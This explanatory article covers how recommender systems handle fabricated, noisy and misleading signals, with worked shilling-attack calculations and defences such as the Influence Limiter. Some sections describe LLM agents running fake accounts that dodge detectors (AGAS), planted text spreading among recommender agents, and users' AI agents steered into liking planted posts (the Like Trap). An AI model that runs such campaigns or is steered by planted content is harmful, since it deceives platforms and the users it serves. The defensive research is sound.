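# Robustness of recommender systems to fabricated, noisy and misleading user signals

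## How behaviour becomes a recommendation, and what can corrupt it

A recommender system is software that uses records of behaviour to choose and rank items for a person. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and social platforms to fill a feed. A user signal is any recorded act from which the software infers a preference. Some signals are wrong, because anyone with an account can add to the record and because people click, watch and buy for many reasons besides taste. Robustness is the degree to which recommendations stay stable and acceptable when some signals are wrong.

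### Explicit and implicit signals

Recommender systems learn from explicit signals, in which the user states a preference (such as a rating, a like or a press of "Not Interested"), and implicit signals, which are by-products of use (such as watch time, a click or a skip). YouTube says on its help pages that its system learns from over 80 billion signals a day. The main ones include watch and search history, which are implicit, and likes, dislikes and survey answers, which are explicit. For the homepage, YouTube relies mostly on watch history.

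Implicit signals are plentiful because people give them without effort, but they are hard to interpret. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for television shows from viewing records alone and set out the difficulties. A person who did not watch a show may dislike it, or may never have heard of it. A purchase may be a gift, or the buyer may have regretted it. A television may be on while the viewer sleeps. Five stars express more liking than three, but more viewing may not, because someone may watch a pleasant series every week and a favourite film only once. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the amount of viewing as a measure of confidence that some preference exists, not of how strong it is.

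In 2011, YouTube found that a click on a video did not mean that the person had watched it. It now also asks viewers to rate videos in surveys, because watch time alone does not show whether they were satisfied.

### From records to a score

Most recommenders use some form of collaborative filtering, which recommends to one person what people with similar records chose. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) illustrates the simplest version with a man called Joe, who likes three films. The system finds other users who liked the same three and checks what else they liked. All of them liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so the system recommends it to Joe first, followed by *Dune*, which two of them liked. The method needs no information about the films themselves.

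Larger systems condense the records into a vector, a short list of numbers, for each user and each item. Koren and colleagues give 20 to 100 numbers as a typical length. Training sets the numbers. Nobody decides in advance what they stand for, but some turn out to have a recognisable meaning, such as how serious or escapist a film is. To predict a user's preference for an item, the system multiplies the matching numbers in their two vectors and adds the results, an operation called the dot product. Suppose a user has the vector (0.9, −0.4), where the first number tracks comedy and the second violence. A film at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68 and a film at (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.18 − 0.36 = −0.18, so the system recommends the first.

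The method of Hu and colleagues shows how training arrives at such vectors. For every pair of user and item, let p be 1 if the user consumed the item and 0 if not, and let r be the amount of consumption, so that two full viewings give r = 2. The confidence is c = 1 + αr, and α = 40 worked well in their experiments. Training then looks for the user vectors x and item vectors y that make the sum of

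c × (p − x·y)²

over all pairs as small as possible, with a penalty on large numbers to stop the model from memorising its data. A show that the user never watched carries a weight of 1, and a single full viewing carries a weight of 41. The computation alternates. It holds the item vectors fixed and solves for the users, then holds the user vectors fixed and solves for the items, typically for about ten rounds.

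This alternation also lets one false record affect other users' recommendations. A forged play changes the vector of the account that made it. That vector helps determine the song's vector, which helps determine the song's score for every other user. False records shift an item's vector most easily when the item has few genuine records.

### Selecting, ranking and retraining

A large platform cannot run its most compute-intensive model on every item each time someone opens a page, so it works in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such pipelines, describes the usual sequence: candidate generation cuts billions of items to a small set, ranking scores that set with a model that uses more computation, and a final pass adjusts the order for aims such as diversity or revenue. *MUSE* (2025) describes advertising on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where on the order of 1,000 items reach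 the ranking stage and the ranking model can use up to 100,000 of the user's past actions.

In the code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed, for example, one model selects posts from accounts that the user does not follow. It turns the user's history and each post into vectors, then picks the posts whose vectors have the highest dot products with the user's. A second model predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on a post, from liking and replying to blocking and reporting. The post's final score is a weighted sum of these predictions, in which a predicted block, mute or report lowers the score.

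Damage at the first stage is hard to undo at the second, because a ranking model can only reorder the items it receives. In *Decision4Rec* (2026), for example, a trained recommender supplied its 30 best candidates, and these included the item the user chose next for only 11.9 to 23.4 per cent of users, depending on the type of product. Some newer systems merge the stages. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou had moved about a quarter of its requests to a single model that generates recommendations directly. That model also learns from user behaviour, so merging the stages does not remove the problem of bad signals.

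Platforms keep training their models after launch. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built to do this. One queue collects clicks and likes, and another collects data about the request that led to them. A program joins the two into training examples, the training machines update the model, and the changed vectors reach the live service every few minutes. A forged or accidental click can affect the live model just as quickly. It can also affect recommendations without any training if the system reads the user's recent history, as X's feed does with every request. The new recommendations then shape the behaviour that trains the next version, creating a feedback loop.

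### Four kinds of bad signal

Suppose a music service logs that account 5512 clicked on a song at 21:14 and played it to the end. At least four explanations are possible that don't involve anyone wanting to hear more songs like it.

- The singer's promoter has bought plays from a company that runs account 5512 and a thousand others. This is a fabricated signal, one from a fake or paid account, made to change recommendations.
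- The account belongs to a fan who has agreed with other fans, in a group chat, to play the song all evening so that the service will suggest it to more people. This is a coordinated signal: the users are real, and they act by agreement in order to steer the system.
- The owner has lent the phone to a niece. This is a noisy signal, meaning an accidental or misattributed one. Mis-clicks and gifts belong here too.
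- A friend has asked the owner for an opinion of the song. The owner listens carefully, dislikes it and tells the friend, but presses nothing in the app. This is a misleading signal: genuine behaviour that the system wrongly reads as a wish for more of the same.

Research often uses broader categories. *Robust Recommender System*, a survey by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), separates malicious attacks, such as fake users, from natural noise, such as accidental clicks and gift purchases. It mentions organised efforts to inflate likes and views but doesn't put them in a separate category. It also doesn't distinguish clicks the user never meant to make from those the user meant but the system misread. These distinctions matter because the problems need different remedies. A better fake-account detector would not help with the niece, nor would a perfect record of who held the phone solve the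 problem of the friend's request.

The entry is identical in all four stories. Other entries sometimes help tell them apart. For example, a thousand accounts that opened in the same week and play only one singer look suspicious. But a fan club playing a song together for an evening can look much like the start of a real hit. Hu and colleagues treat repeated plays as evidence of real liking, but repetition mainly helps rule out one-off accidents. Under their formula, a bot account that plays a song ten times gets a weight of 401 for that song, while a listener who plays it once gets 41.

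Traditional denoising removes unreliable signals or gives them less weight. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) names the lack of accurate noise labels as one reason why it relies on assumptions that generalise poorly. In *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024) point out that standard outlier tests can discard a whole category of ratings, such as every one-star rating, and so distort what honest users said. They also cite work by Adamopoulos, who found that removing suspected fraud before running the recommender can have lasting negative effects. Their own method keeps the suspect ratings and limits how much a large error can influence the result.

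### Unusual users and restricted items

Even honest records can be hard to handle if they are unlike most of the training data. These are called edge-case profiles, and they include records that are empty, very long, contradictory or shared. Koren and colleagues discuss the cold start problem, in which new users have supplied too few ratings to reveal their tastes, and households where the person who does the rating can change over time. If a user has watch history off and no significant earlier history, YouTube shows a homepage with a search bar and a menu instead of recommendations.

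Rare items cause a related problem. Liu and colleagues observed that popular identifiers in ByteDance's data may occur millions of times and unpopular ones no more than ten, which is too few to learn a good vector. Monolith filters out identifiers that occur fewer than a set number of times, on the reasoning that this does not harm the model's quality. That may well be true of the model as a whole, but a person whose entire record consists of rare items could still get worse recommendations.

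A restricted item is one that a rule, a law or the user's age or settings should keep out of that user's recommendations. X's code removes such items with filters that are separate from scoring. Before scoring, filters remove posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, posts with muted words and subscription content the user cannot open. After the final selection, another filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent or gory material. The separation matters because a user's predicted interest in an item doesn't make it permissible to show. If a child spends a long time watching violent clips, the predicted score of the next one may rise, but the filter still has to remove it.

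### Scoring a list

To test a recommender without live users, researchers usually hide part of the log, train on the rest and check how much of the hidden part the system recommends. Suppose they hide four films that a user named Ana watched, and the system returns a list of five films, of which the second and fourth are hidden ones.

The hit rate for Ana is 1, because at least one recommendation was right. Recall is the share of the hidden films that the list contains, here 2 out of 4, or 0.5. The third score, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), also rewards placing correct films higher in the list. A correct film at position n adds 1/log₂(n + 1), so Ana's list scores 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. A perfect list, with all four films at the top, would score 2.56. Her nDCG is 1.06/2.56, or 0.41. If the system moved her two correct films to the top two positions, nDCG would rise to 0.64, but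 hit rate and recall would not change. Researchers then average each score over all users.

The same metric name can refer to different calculations. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, ran identical predictions through ten software libraries and got nDCG values from 0.08 to 0.463, the highest of which was caused by a bug. Most libraries that computed a hit rate returned 0.475, but one returned 1.15 because it counted correct items instead of users with at least one correct item. Some papers, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, use "hit rate" to mean recall. The two are equal when the test hides a single item per user, as in *Not All Is Lost* (2026). Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines its metrics.

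The hidden items are a deeper problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) explains that they come from the observed log and stand in for true preferences, which nobody has observed. If the niece's cartoons are among the hidden items, a system that recommends cartoons to her uncle scores a hit.

### A formal definition of robustness, and its gaps

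Zhang and colleagues turn such scores into a test of robustness. Let D be the clean training data and Δ any change to it, such as added fake users or altered records. Let P(D) be the performance, on a fixed test set, of the model that results from training on D. The recommender is robust if

|P(D) − P(D + Δ)| ≤ ε for every Δ of size at most δ.

No change of size δ or smaller may shift performance by more than ε. Somebody has to choose both limits. When Zhang and colleagues added 10 per cent random mis-clicks to a dataset of news reading, the nDCG of a standard vector-based model fell by about 22 per cent. That result would be acceptable to a platform that tolerates a fall of 25 per cent, but not to one that tolerates only 10. The definition also covers every change within δ, and an experiment can test only a handful, so it can show that a system is not robust but cannot show that it is. Proving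 robustness takes a mathematical guarantee, and the method of this kind that the survey describes covers only one family of models, factorisation machines.

The definition also covers only training data. Zhang and colleagues chose this limit because some collaborative filtering systems cannot respond to new users until somebody updates the model. But if a system reads the latest history at each request, someone else's viewing on a user's account in the afternoon can change the user's feed that evening, even though the trained model stays the same. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) describes a method that tries to find and filter out corrupted entries in a user's history before a language model makes the recommendation.

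Averages can hide harm to individual users, as an example in the survey shows. Two users each have eight suitable items and receive three recommendations. With clean data, the first user gets one suitable item and the second gets two. With corrupted data, the first gets two and the second gets one. The average stays the same, so the measured change is zero, even though the second user's list is worse. Measures of rank-list sensitivity can detect such shifts because they compare the lists themselves. Averages can also miss attacks that promote a single product. As Zhang and colleagues note, attackers often want exposure for an item and have no interest in lowering accuracy, so they can succeed while P barely changes.

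If P is an accuracy score, the definition does not account for restricted items. The fifth film on Ana's list was wrong, so it added nothing to her scores. If corrupted data replaced it with a film the service is legally forbidden to show her, that film would also add nothing, and her hit rate, recall and nDCG would not change. If she had already watched the forbidden film and it was among the hidden items, her recall and nDCG would rise, and her hit rate would stay at 1.

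## Fake profiles that promote one item: the shilling experiments

A shilling attack, or profile injection, adds fake user profiles to a recommender's records to promote or demote an item. The profiles enter the training data, so shilling is a form of poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) calls promotion a push attack and demotion a nuke attack. Most experiments use push attacks. Researchers take a public dataset, pick a target item, add fake users and retrain the recommender. They then count how many genuine users get the target in their top 10 or 20 recommendations.

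### How eighteen accounts change a recommendation

Suppose a shop shows next to each item the other items whose buyers overlap most with its own. It measures the overlap by cosine similarity, the number of shared buyers divided by the square root of the product of the two buyer counts. Items A and B each have 100 buyers, and 40 people bought both, so their similarity is 40/√(100 × 100) = 0.40. Target T has 4 buyers, one of whom also bought A, so its similarity to A is 1/√(100 × 4) = 0.05.

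An attacker now opens 18 accounts and uses each to buy A and T. The similarity between T and A rises to 19/√(118 × 22) = 0.373. The similarity between B and A falls to 40/√(118 × 100) = 0.368, because A has gained 18 buyers who did not buy B. As a result, the page for A lists T above B.

Eighteen accounts were enough because T had so few buyers. If T had started with 100 genuine buyers, one of whom had also bought A, the attacker would have needed 48 accounts. A's popularity matters much more. If A and B each had 100,000 buyers, with 40,000 in common, and T still had 4 buyers, the attack would take about 16,000 accounts.

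A common precaution is to reduce a similarity score when it rests on few shared buyers, for example by multiplying it by overlap/(overlap + 50). This cuts T's original score from 0.05 to 0.001, and it works well against coincidences, such as one customer who happened to buy both items. But every fake account also adds to the overlap, and 27 of them lift T's score to 0.160, above B's 0.158. That is only nine more accounts than the attack needs without the precaution.

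Moosleitner, Specht and Zangerle (2021), in *Co-rating Attacks on Recommendation Algorithms*, describe a case of this kind on a live platform. In December 2002 the British news site The Register reported that a group had repeatedly viewed two unrelated books on Amazon so that the second would appear on the first one's page among the items other customers had viewed. It is unknown how many people took part or how many views they needed. If they used their own accounts, their views were coordinated rather than fabricated, but they would affect the view counts in the same way.

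### Random, average and bandwagon attacks

Early research on shilling dealt mostly with star ratings and with recommenders that match users with similar tastes. An account that has rated only the target item resembles no other user, so its five-star rating doesn't affect anyone's recommendations. Attackers therefore also rate other items, called filler items, to make the account a "neighbour" of genuine users and to make it look more ordinary.

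The classic attacks differ mainly in their filler ratings. In a random attack, the account rates randomly chosen items, with scores scattered around the system-wide average. In an average attack, the scores lie close to each item's own average, which takes more knowledge but looks more like real users' behaviour. A bandwagon attack adds high ratings for a few bestsellers, because many genuine users have rated those too. A segment attack uses detailed knowledge of users' preferences to reach a particular group, such as horror film fans.

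How well these attacks work depends on the algorithm. Moosleitner and colleagues tested six algorithms on MovieLens-100K, a public set of 100,000 film ratings. They chose a film with a single rating as the target and added high ratings in pairs, one for the target and one for a film that a particular user loved. They retrained the algorithm after every pair, up to 100 pairs, and counted the attack as successful if the target reached the top 10 in the average ranking over all users. When a new account supplied the ratings, the attack succeeded only against a clustering method. When the ratings came from the existing account most similar to the chosen user, it succeeded against every algorithm except the two based on matrix factorisation, which represents users and items as vectors.

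This experiment is better evidence about the algorithms than about fake accounts. A single account supplied all the pairs in each attack, so a shop that accepts only one rating per customer per item would have stopped the attack after the first pair. The more successful variant also required control of a genuine user's account.

A newer test used more fake accounts, but the simple attacks still had almost no effect. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added 60 fake users to MovieLens-1M, a larger film dataset, after reducing it to 6,014 real users. The attacks promoted five films at once, and a hit meant that at least one of them appeared in a user's top 20. Against a standard factorisation model, randomly chosen filler raised the hit rate from 2.94 to 2.96 per cent, and mixing in popular films raised it to 2.98 per cent. Both changes are smaller than the variation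 between repeated runs.

### Choosing profiles by optimisation

Modern attacks calculate the filler. Let R be the records of the real users, F the records of the fake ones, and θ the numbers that the recommender learns. The attack then consists of two nested problems:

- Outer problem: choose F so that the attack loss L_atk(θ*) is as small as possible.
- Inner problem: θ* is the value of θ that minimises the ordinary training loss on R and F together.

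In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the fake profiles, and in the inner problem, the platform retrains its model as usual. The attack loss is small when the trained model scores the target item highly relative to all other items for many genuine users. The attacker can add fake users only up to a fixed share of the number of real users, and each fake user can interact with only a limited number of items.

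There are too many possible sets of fake profiles to try them all. With 3,232 films and 60 fake users who each pick 38, the formula in the paper by Xie and colleagues gives a number of combinations about 8,000 digits long. Gradient-based attacks therefore treat each yes-or-no entry in F as a number that can change gradually. They repeatedly train the model, calculate how a small change in each entry would affect the attack loss, adjust the entries and keep the 38 highest for each fake user.

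An outsider rarely knows which model a platform uses, so the attacker trains a surrogate model as a substitute. Xie and colleagues used one that minimises the same kind of weighted squared error as the television recommender of Hu, Koren and Volinsky. Profiles fitted to a surrogate are less effective against other types of model. In one test, an earlier gradient-based attack called RevAdv raised the targets' top-10 hit rate by 32 per cent on the same type of model as the surrogate, but by only 16 to 22 per cent on three other types.

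SharpAP adds a third problem between training the surrogate and improving the fake profiles. It shifts the trained surrogate's learned numbers slightly in the direction that hurts the attack most, then improves the profiles against this shifted model. Profiles that still work should depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities. The table shows top-20 hit rates when there is one fake user for every 100 real ones. BPR learns to rank items that a user chose above items the user did not choose, and LightGCN passes information along the links between users and items.

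| Dataset and attacked model | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, same type as surrogate | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| Amazon-book, BPR | 0.116% | 0.125% | 0.140% |

SharpAP helps most when the attacked model differs from the surrogate, as intended. The paper reports that it raises the hit rate on BPR by 48 per cent, but that is relative to no attack. Relative to RevAdv, the gain is 30 per cent. The 60 fake users got at least one of the five films recommended to about 84 more of the 6,014 real users.

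Xie and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why the profiles transfer, which assumes that the attacked model's learned parameters are close to the surrogate's. This assumption is hard to justify, because rotating all user and item vectors together can change the parameters greatly without changing any dot product or recommendation. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

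Obscure targets were much harder to promote. On BPR, RevAdv with SharpAP raised the hit rate from 4.67 to 7.62 per cent for popular films and from 0.29 to 0.48 per cent for unpopular ones. The relative gain is about the same, but the unpopular films still reached almost nobody. In the shop example, T was easy to promote because it was obscure, but it only had to come close to one item. A film has to beat thousands of others in a user's personal ranking, and Xie and colleagues suggest that unpopular films start out farther from real users in the vector space.

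Attackers can also aim the same approach at one group of users. When they targeted the 1,705 women in the dataset, the gap between women's and men's top-10 hit rates for popular films on BPR grew from 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points. Other researchers use generative models to design the fake profiles. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025), for example, uses a diffusion model, a type of generator better known for producing images. The fake users it creates promote a target item and are harder to detect.

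### Looking for accounts that disagree

One older way to find fake profiles is to look for ratings that differ from other users'. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes one such measure, rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA). For each item a user rated, it takes the distance between the user's rating and the item's average, and divides it by the item's number of ratings. The user's RDMA is the mean of these values. Disagreement about items with few ratings counts for more, which makes sense because a few ratings can change their averages.

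Suppose that T's four genuine buyers each gave it two stars. A fake account gives it five stars, which brings the average of the five ratings to 2.6. The fake rating differs from that average by 2.4, so T contributes 2.4/5 = 0.48 to the account's score. If the account has also rated two popular items exactly at their averages, its RDMA is 0.48/3 = 0.16. With 29 such items, its RDMA is 0.016. The average attack's filler ratings therefore hide the account as well as giving it influence.

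A larger attack can be harder to detect even without more filler. If 18 fake accounts give T five stars, its average rises to 4.45, and T adds only 0.55/22 = 0.025 to each fake account's score. It now adds 2.45/22 = 0.11 to the score of each of the four genuine buyers, so their ratings look more suspicious than the fake ones on this item.

RDMA also needs ratings, so it doesn't work on purchases or plays, which have no star value. Other detectors compare accounts for similarity, or search for groups of accounts that share unusual sets of items. Some learn from labelled examples, but researchers typically produce these by simulating known attacks, so a new kind of attack may look unlike anything in the training set. According to Zhang and colleagues, a lower threshold may catch more fraud but risks flagging genuine users. Some newer systems reduce the harm from mistakes by estimating during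 training how likely each user is to be genuine, and weighting that user's records accordingly instead of deleting them.

### Training a model to resist small changes

Adversarial training leaves the suspect accounts in place and makes the model less sensitive to them. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe for ranking models, training looks for the numbers Θ that minimise

L(D | Θ) + λ × L(D | Θ + Δ).

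L is the ranking loss on the data D. Δ is the change to the model's vectors, within a set size limit, that makes the second loss as large as possible, and λ sets how much this second loss counts. Training repeatedly finds the small shift that would damage the rankings most, then adjusts the vectors so that the rankings hold up under it. It shifts the vectors because identifiers, such as film numbers, are discrete and can't be shifted slightly. Fake profiles work by moving vectors, so they now have to move them farther to change anyone's recommendations. SharpAP uses the same kind of worst-case step to help the attacker.

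Zhang and colleagues compared several defences against a bandwagon attack on news-reading data and found that the best choice depended on the recommender model. For a matrix factorisation model, the best defence was PamaCF, a form of adversarial training that varies the size of the parameter shift from user to user. It cut the target's nDCG by 89 per cent, while the best detector cut it by 55 per cent. For SASRec, a model that learns from the sequence of a user's clicks, a detector called LoRec cut the target's nDCG by 96 per cent, but two forms of adversarial training raised it by 6 and 25 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that shifting the parameters disrupts inference in a sequential model.

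The bandwagon attack is also old and follows a fixed procedure. Xie and colleagues tried three defences against the SharpAP attack on BPR. Without a defence, SharpAP put at least one target item in the top 10 of 1.81 per cent of users. Removing statistical outliers reduced this to 1.62 per cent. Adversarial poisoning training, which adds invented profiles chosen to counteract the harmful ones, reduced it to 1.54 per cent, and PamaCF reduced it to 1.46 per cent. Even with these defences, SharpAP reached more users than the RevAdv attack did with no defence (1.25 per cent). In a plot of the accounts, RevAdv's fake users formed tight clusters, while SharpAP's were scattered among the real users.

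### A group attack that adapts

The attacks described so far fix their profiles before the platform responds. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents AGAS, an attack that adapts as it runs. Language-model agents operate the fake accounts, and a Coordinator agent gives each account a role in every round. Some accounts rate ordinary items to test whether the recommender still counts their actions, while others build up a harmless-looking history, promote the target item or do nothing. If the target stops rising, or the accounts begin to look too much alike, the Coordinator can slow the campaign and pause the most suspicious accounts. It tracks the target's rank only through the recommendations that its own accounts receive, so it does not need access to the platform's model. It does need real users' records,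 which it uses, for example, to find other items that people connected to the target have often rated.

The researchers ran the attack for 18 rounds, varied the number of fake accounts between 0.5 and 3 per cent of users, and retrained each recommender from scratch on the poisoned data. On MovieLens-100K with a matrix factorisation model, the target item appeared in the top 10 recommendations of 0.2 per cent of genuine users without an attack. This rose to 1.4 per cent under the best earlier attack and 4.0 per cent under AGAS. On Amazon reviews, AGAS raised the figure from 0.04 to 1.6 per cent. Genuine users' other recommendations stayed nearly as accurate as before.

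AGAS's lead was much smaller when Nguyen and colleagues ran it and two earlier agent-based attacks on the same language models. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS scored 4.15 per cent and the next-best attack 3.52 per cent. With Gemma 2 2B, a small model that can run on a laptop, the figures were 2.24 and 1.86 per cent. Better language models strengthened all three attacks, and today's best models are well ahead of those tested.

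AGAS was also harder for five detectors to identify than three earlier attacks. Nguyen and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) with recall (the share of fake accounts that are flagged). Across five datasets, the detectors scored 0.67 to 0.93 against the earlier attacks and 0.29 to 0.35 against AGAS. Its accounts take turns and switch roles, so fewer accounts have odd histories and fewer groups act together.

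These scores are a poor guide to how the detectors would perform on a live platform. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the accounts in the detector tests were fake, although the attack used at most 3 per cent. One detector caught 92 per cent of the accounts of an older attack, PoisonRec, with a precision of 0.915, which implies that it also flagged about 5 per cent of genuine users. With the same error rates, if only 1 per cent of accounts were fake, about five in six flagged accounts would be genuine.

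The AGAS figures are also odd because they imply that the same detector flagged more than half of the genuine users but only about a third of the fakes, even though the genuine users came from the same dataset as before. An adaptive attack is plausibly harder to detect, but the size of the drop in detection is hard to trust. Capping every account's influence would avoid this problem because it would not require telling fake accounts from real ones.

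### When users and items are AI agents

Some experimental recommenders give each user and each item its own language-model agent. In one such system, AgentCF, a user's agent compares two items and updates a written memory of the user's preferences. The items' agents then rewrite the items' descriptions. An attacker can plant an idea in one of these texts instead of forging clicks, and the idea can spread as the agents interact.

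Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, tested attacks on a multi-agent collaborative filtering system with 100 user agents and data from MovieLens-100K. In the main experiments, they compromised 25 per cent of both the user agents and the item agents. In one attack, the compromised agents promoted an obscure concept, such as "Letterist cinema", and a separate language model checked how many other agents had added it to their memories. In the standard set-up, with 100 items, the concept reached 32.2 per cent of the remaining user agents and 62.5 per cent of the remaining item agents.

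A defence that learns to spot compromised agents and block their outgoing messages reduced the share of user agents the concept reached to 5.9 per cent, but the share of item agents only to 47.4 per cent. Checking only the user agents would therefore have made the defence look much more effective than it was. When each user agent considered one item at a time instead of two, the defence did not protect item agents at all. The concept reached 59.9 per cent of them with the defence and 56.6 per cent without it.

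The way agents store information also affects which attacks last. Small changes to the wording of an item's description tended to disappear because the agents keep rewriting their memories as summaries, but changes to the meaning survived. Systems built on newer language models were harder to attack, whereas in AGAS better models helped the attacker. Hu, Xie and colleagues think that newer models are more likely to correct false information when they update a profile.

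These percentages measure whether an idea entered an agent's memory, which may or may not change what the system recommends, so they can't be compared with the hit rates above. An attacker who controls a quarter of all agents is also far more powerful than one who adds 1 per cent of fake users. The results show how planted text can spread inside such a system, but they come from one small dataset.

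### The Like Trap

Some people let AI agents run their social media accounts, and the agents' likes then shape what appears in their feeds. In *The Like Trap* (2026), Xing, He and Li studied whether an outsider could use this to gradually take over a feed. The attacker supplies only the posts, and the victim's own agent likes them, so the attack doesn't need fake accounts to like anything.

The experiment used a simplified version of OASIS, a simulated social platform. Its recommender turns the user's profile and every post into vectors. A post's score is its similarity to the profile, multiplied by 1 plus its average similarity to the last five posts the user liked. Suppose a normal post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a planted post has 0.68. The normal post ranks higher if the user hasn't liked any posts. If the user then likes five posts with an average similarity of 0.95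 to the planted post and 0.54 to the normal one, the planted post scores 0.68 × 1.95 = 1.33 and the normal post scores 0.80 × 1.54 = 1.23, so the planted post ranks higher.

Xing and colleagues built a chain of posts on this principle. The first planted posts matched the user's profile closely, and each of four later stages matched it a little less while still resembling the stage before. They placed 200 planted posts among 2,000 normal ones and ran the simulation for 50 user profiles and 400 rounds. In each round the agent saw 10 posts, drawn at random from the 100 highest-scoring.

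With six language models as the agent, posts from the last stage filled half of the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds. Between 48 and 68 of the planted posts became candidates for the feed although their similarity to the profile would not have qualified them on its own. The feed drifted even with GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek v4 pro, which liked the planted posts about as often as normal ones. A test with OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, gave similar results.

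The chain matters less than the theory suggests. When the researchers planted only the last stage, its posts still became candidates for 40 of the 50 users, because some normal posts resembled them and liking those had the same effect as liking the earlier stages. The formula made more difference. Later stages appeared sooner when likes counted for more, and somewhat later when the system averaged over 10 or 20 likes instead of five. A platform could slow such a drift by giving likes less weight and averaging over more of them.

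The simulation also made the attack easier than it would be on a live platform. The attacker knew the text of the user's profile, no other users influenced the ranking, and the researchers removed the effect of a post's age. Liked posts also left the pool. An agent that likes a tenth of what it sees would use up about one post per round, so the supply of well-matched normal posts shrank, whereas a live platform would keep adding new ones. Some real feeds, such as X's, also weigh signs that a user would dislike a post. The experiment shows that rewarding similarity to past likes can move a feed away from a user's profile, but it does not measure how fast this would happen on X or any other real service.

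### From public datasets to live platforms

Fake profiles have much less effect when the catalogue is large. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the Amazon-book dataset had 52,643 users and 91,599 items, compared with 3,232 items in MovieLens-1M. Major platforms have even larger catalogues. On Amazon-book, the attacks used about 526 fake users, or 1 per cent of the number of real ones. Against BPR, RevAdv with SharpAP put at least one of five target books into the top 20 of only about 13 more people. The most successful combination of attack and model on this dataset added only about 48.

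A budget set as a percentage also obscures how many accounts an attack needs. On a service with 100 million users, 1 per cent would mean a million fake accounts, each with a believable history. The experiments treat these accounts as free and permanent, but a real attacker has to create them and keep them from being deleted. Xie and colleagues also let the attacker see all the real users' records, arguing that people can collect such data from public profiles and open interfaces. That may be realistic for a site with public reviews, but much less so for private watch histories. AGAS also uses real users' records, and it too has been tested only on recommenders that researchers trained offline.

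Other simplifications may understate the danger. Xie and colleagues removed users and books with fewer than 10 interactions from the Amazon data, which excluded the items that a few fake profiles can shift most easily. The experiments also use fixed datasets and stop after retraining, so they cannot show whether the effect would last on a live service. Real users who see the promoted item may click on it, which can keep it in circulation after the fake accounts have gone, or they may ignore it and the effect may fade.

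There is little evidence from real platforms. The Amazon case of 2002 shows that people have tried to manipulate recommendations in this way, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 report in The New York Times on the trade in fake YouTube views. Neither includes a measurement of how other users' recommendations changed.

The laboratory hit rates are therefore poor forecasts for a large platform as a whole, but a large platform contains many small markets. An attacker who wants to reach the buyers of one specialist item does not need fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of all users. In the shop example, 18 accounts were enough because A had 100 buyers, and 18 would still be enough if the shop had a hundred million other customers.

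## Capping what any one account can do: the influence limiter

The 18 fake accounts in the shop example succeeded because each counted as much as a genuine customer from its first purchase. A platform can give every new account very little influence and let it earn more, rather than trying to find the fake ones. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes one such method, the Influence Limiter. At the time, people could buy votes for articles on the news site Digg.

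### How an account earns influence

The Influence Limiter works on the predictions for one person, the target, or for a group of people who receive the same recommendations. Whenever someone rates an item, the system records how far that rating moves the target's prediction. If the target later rates the same item, the system raises the rater's reputation when the change improved the prediction and lowers it when the change made the prediction worse. Reputation limits how far the rater's next rating can move a prediction, so that the harm it could do never exceeds the net improvement from the rater's earlier ratings plus a small starting allowance.

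Suppose predictions run from 0 (the target will dislike the film) to 1 (the target will like it). The current prediction is 0.50, and a new rating would move it to 0.90. If the rater's cap is 10 per cent, the prediction moves only a tenth of the way, to 0.50 + 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.54.

Suppose also that the system measures error as the squared difference between the prediction and the target's verdict. If the target likes the film, the error falls from 0.250 to 0.212 and the rater gains 0.038. If not, the error rises to 0.292 and the rater loses 0.042. With this measure, the cap can equal the reputation. Moving a prediction a tenth of the way can never add more than 0.10 to the squared error, so a reputation of 0.10 cannot fall below zero.

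Resnick and Sami compare the influence limiter to a prediction market, where traders profit by moving the price towards the true outcome. A rater who repeats the current prediction earns nothing, and one who wants to maximize their influence does best by rating honestly.

### The limit on damage and the cost to newcomers

Let n be the number of fake accounts the system must withstand, and c the total damage the platform will accept. Each account starts with a reputation of c/n and can do no more net harm than that, so n accounts can do at most c between them. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. With n = 1,000 and c = 1, an account starts at 0.001, and its first rating in the example above would move the prediction from 0.50 to 0.5004. Together, the thousand accounts can add at most 1 to the target's total squared error, the same amount as one completely wrong prediction.

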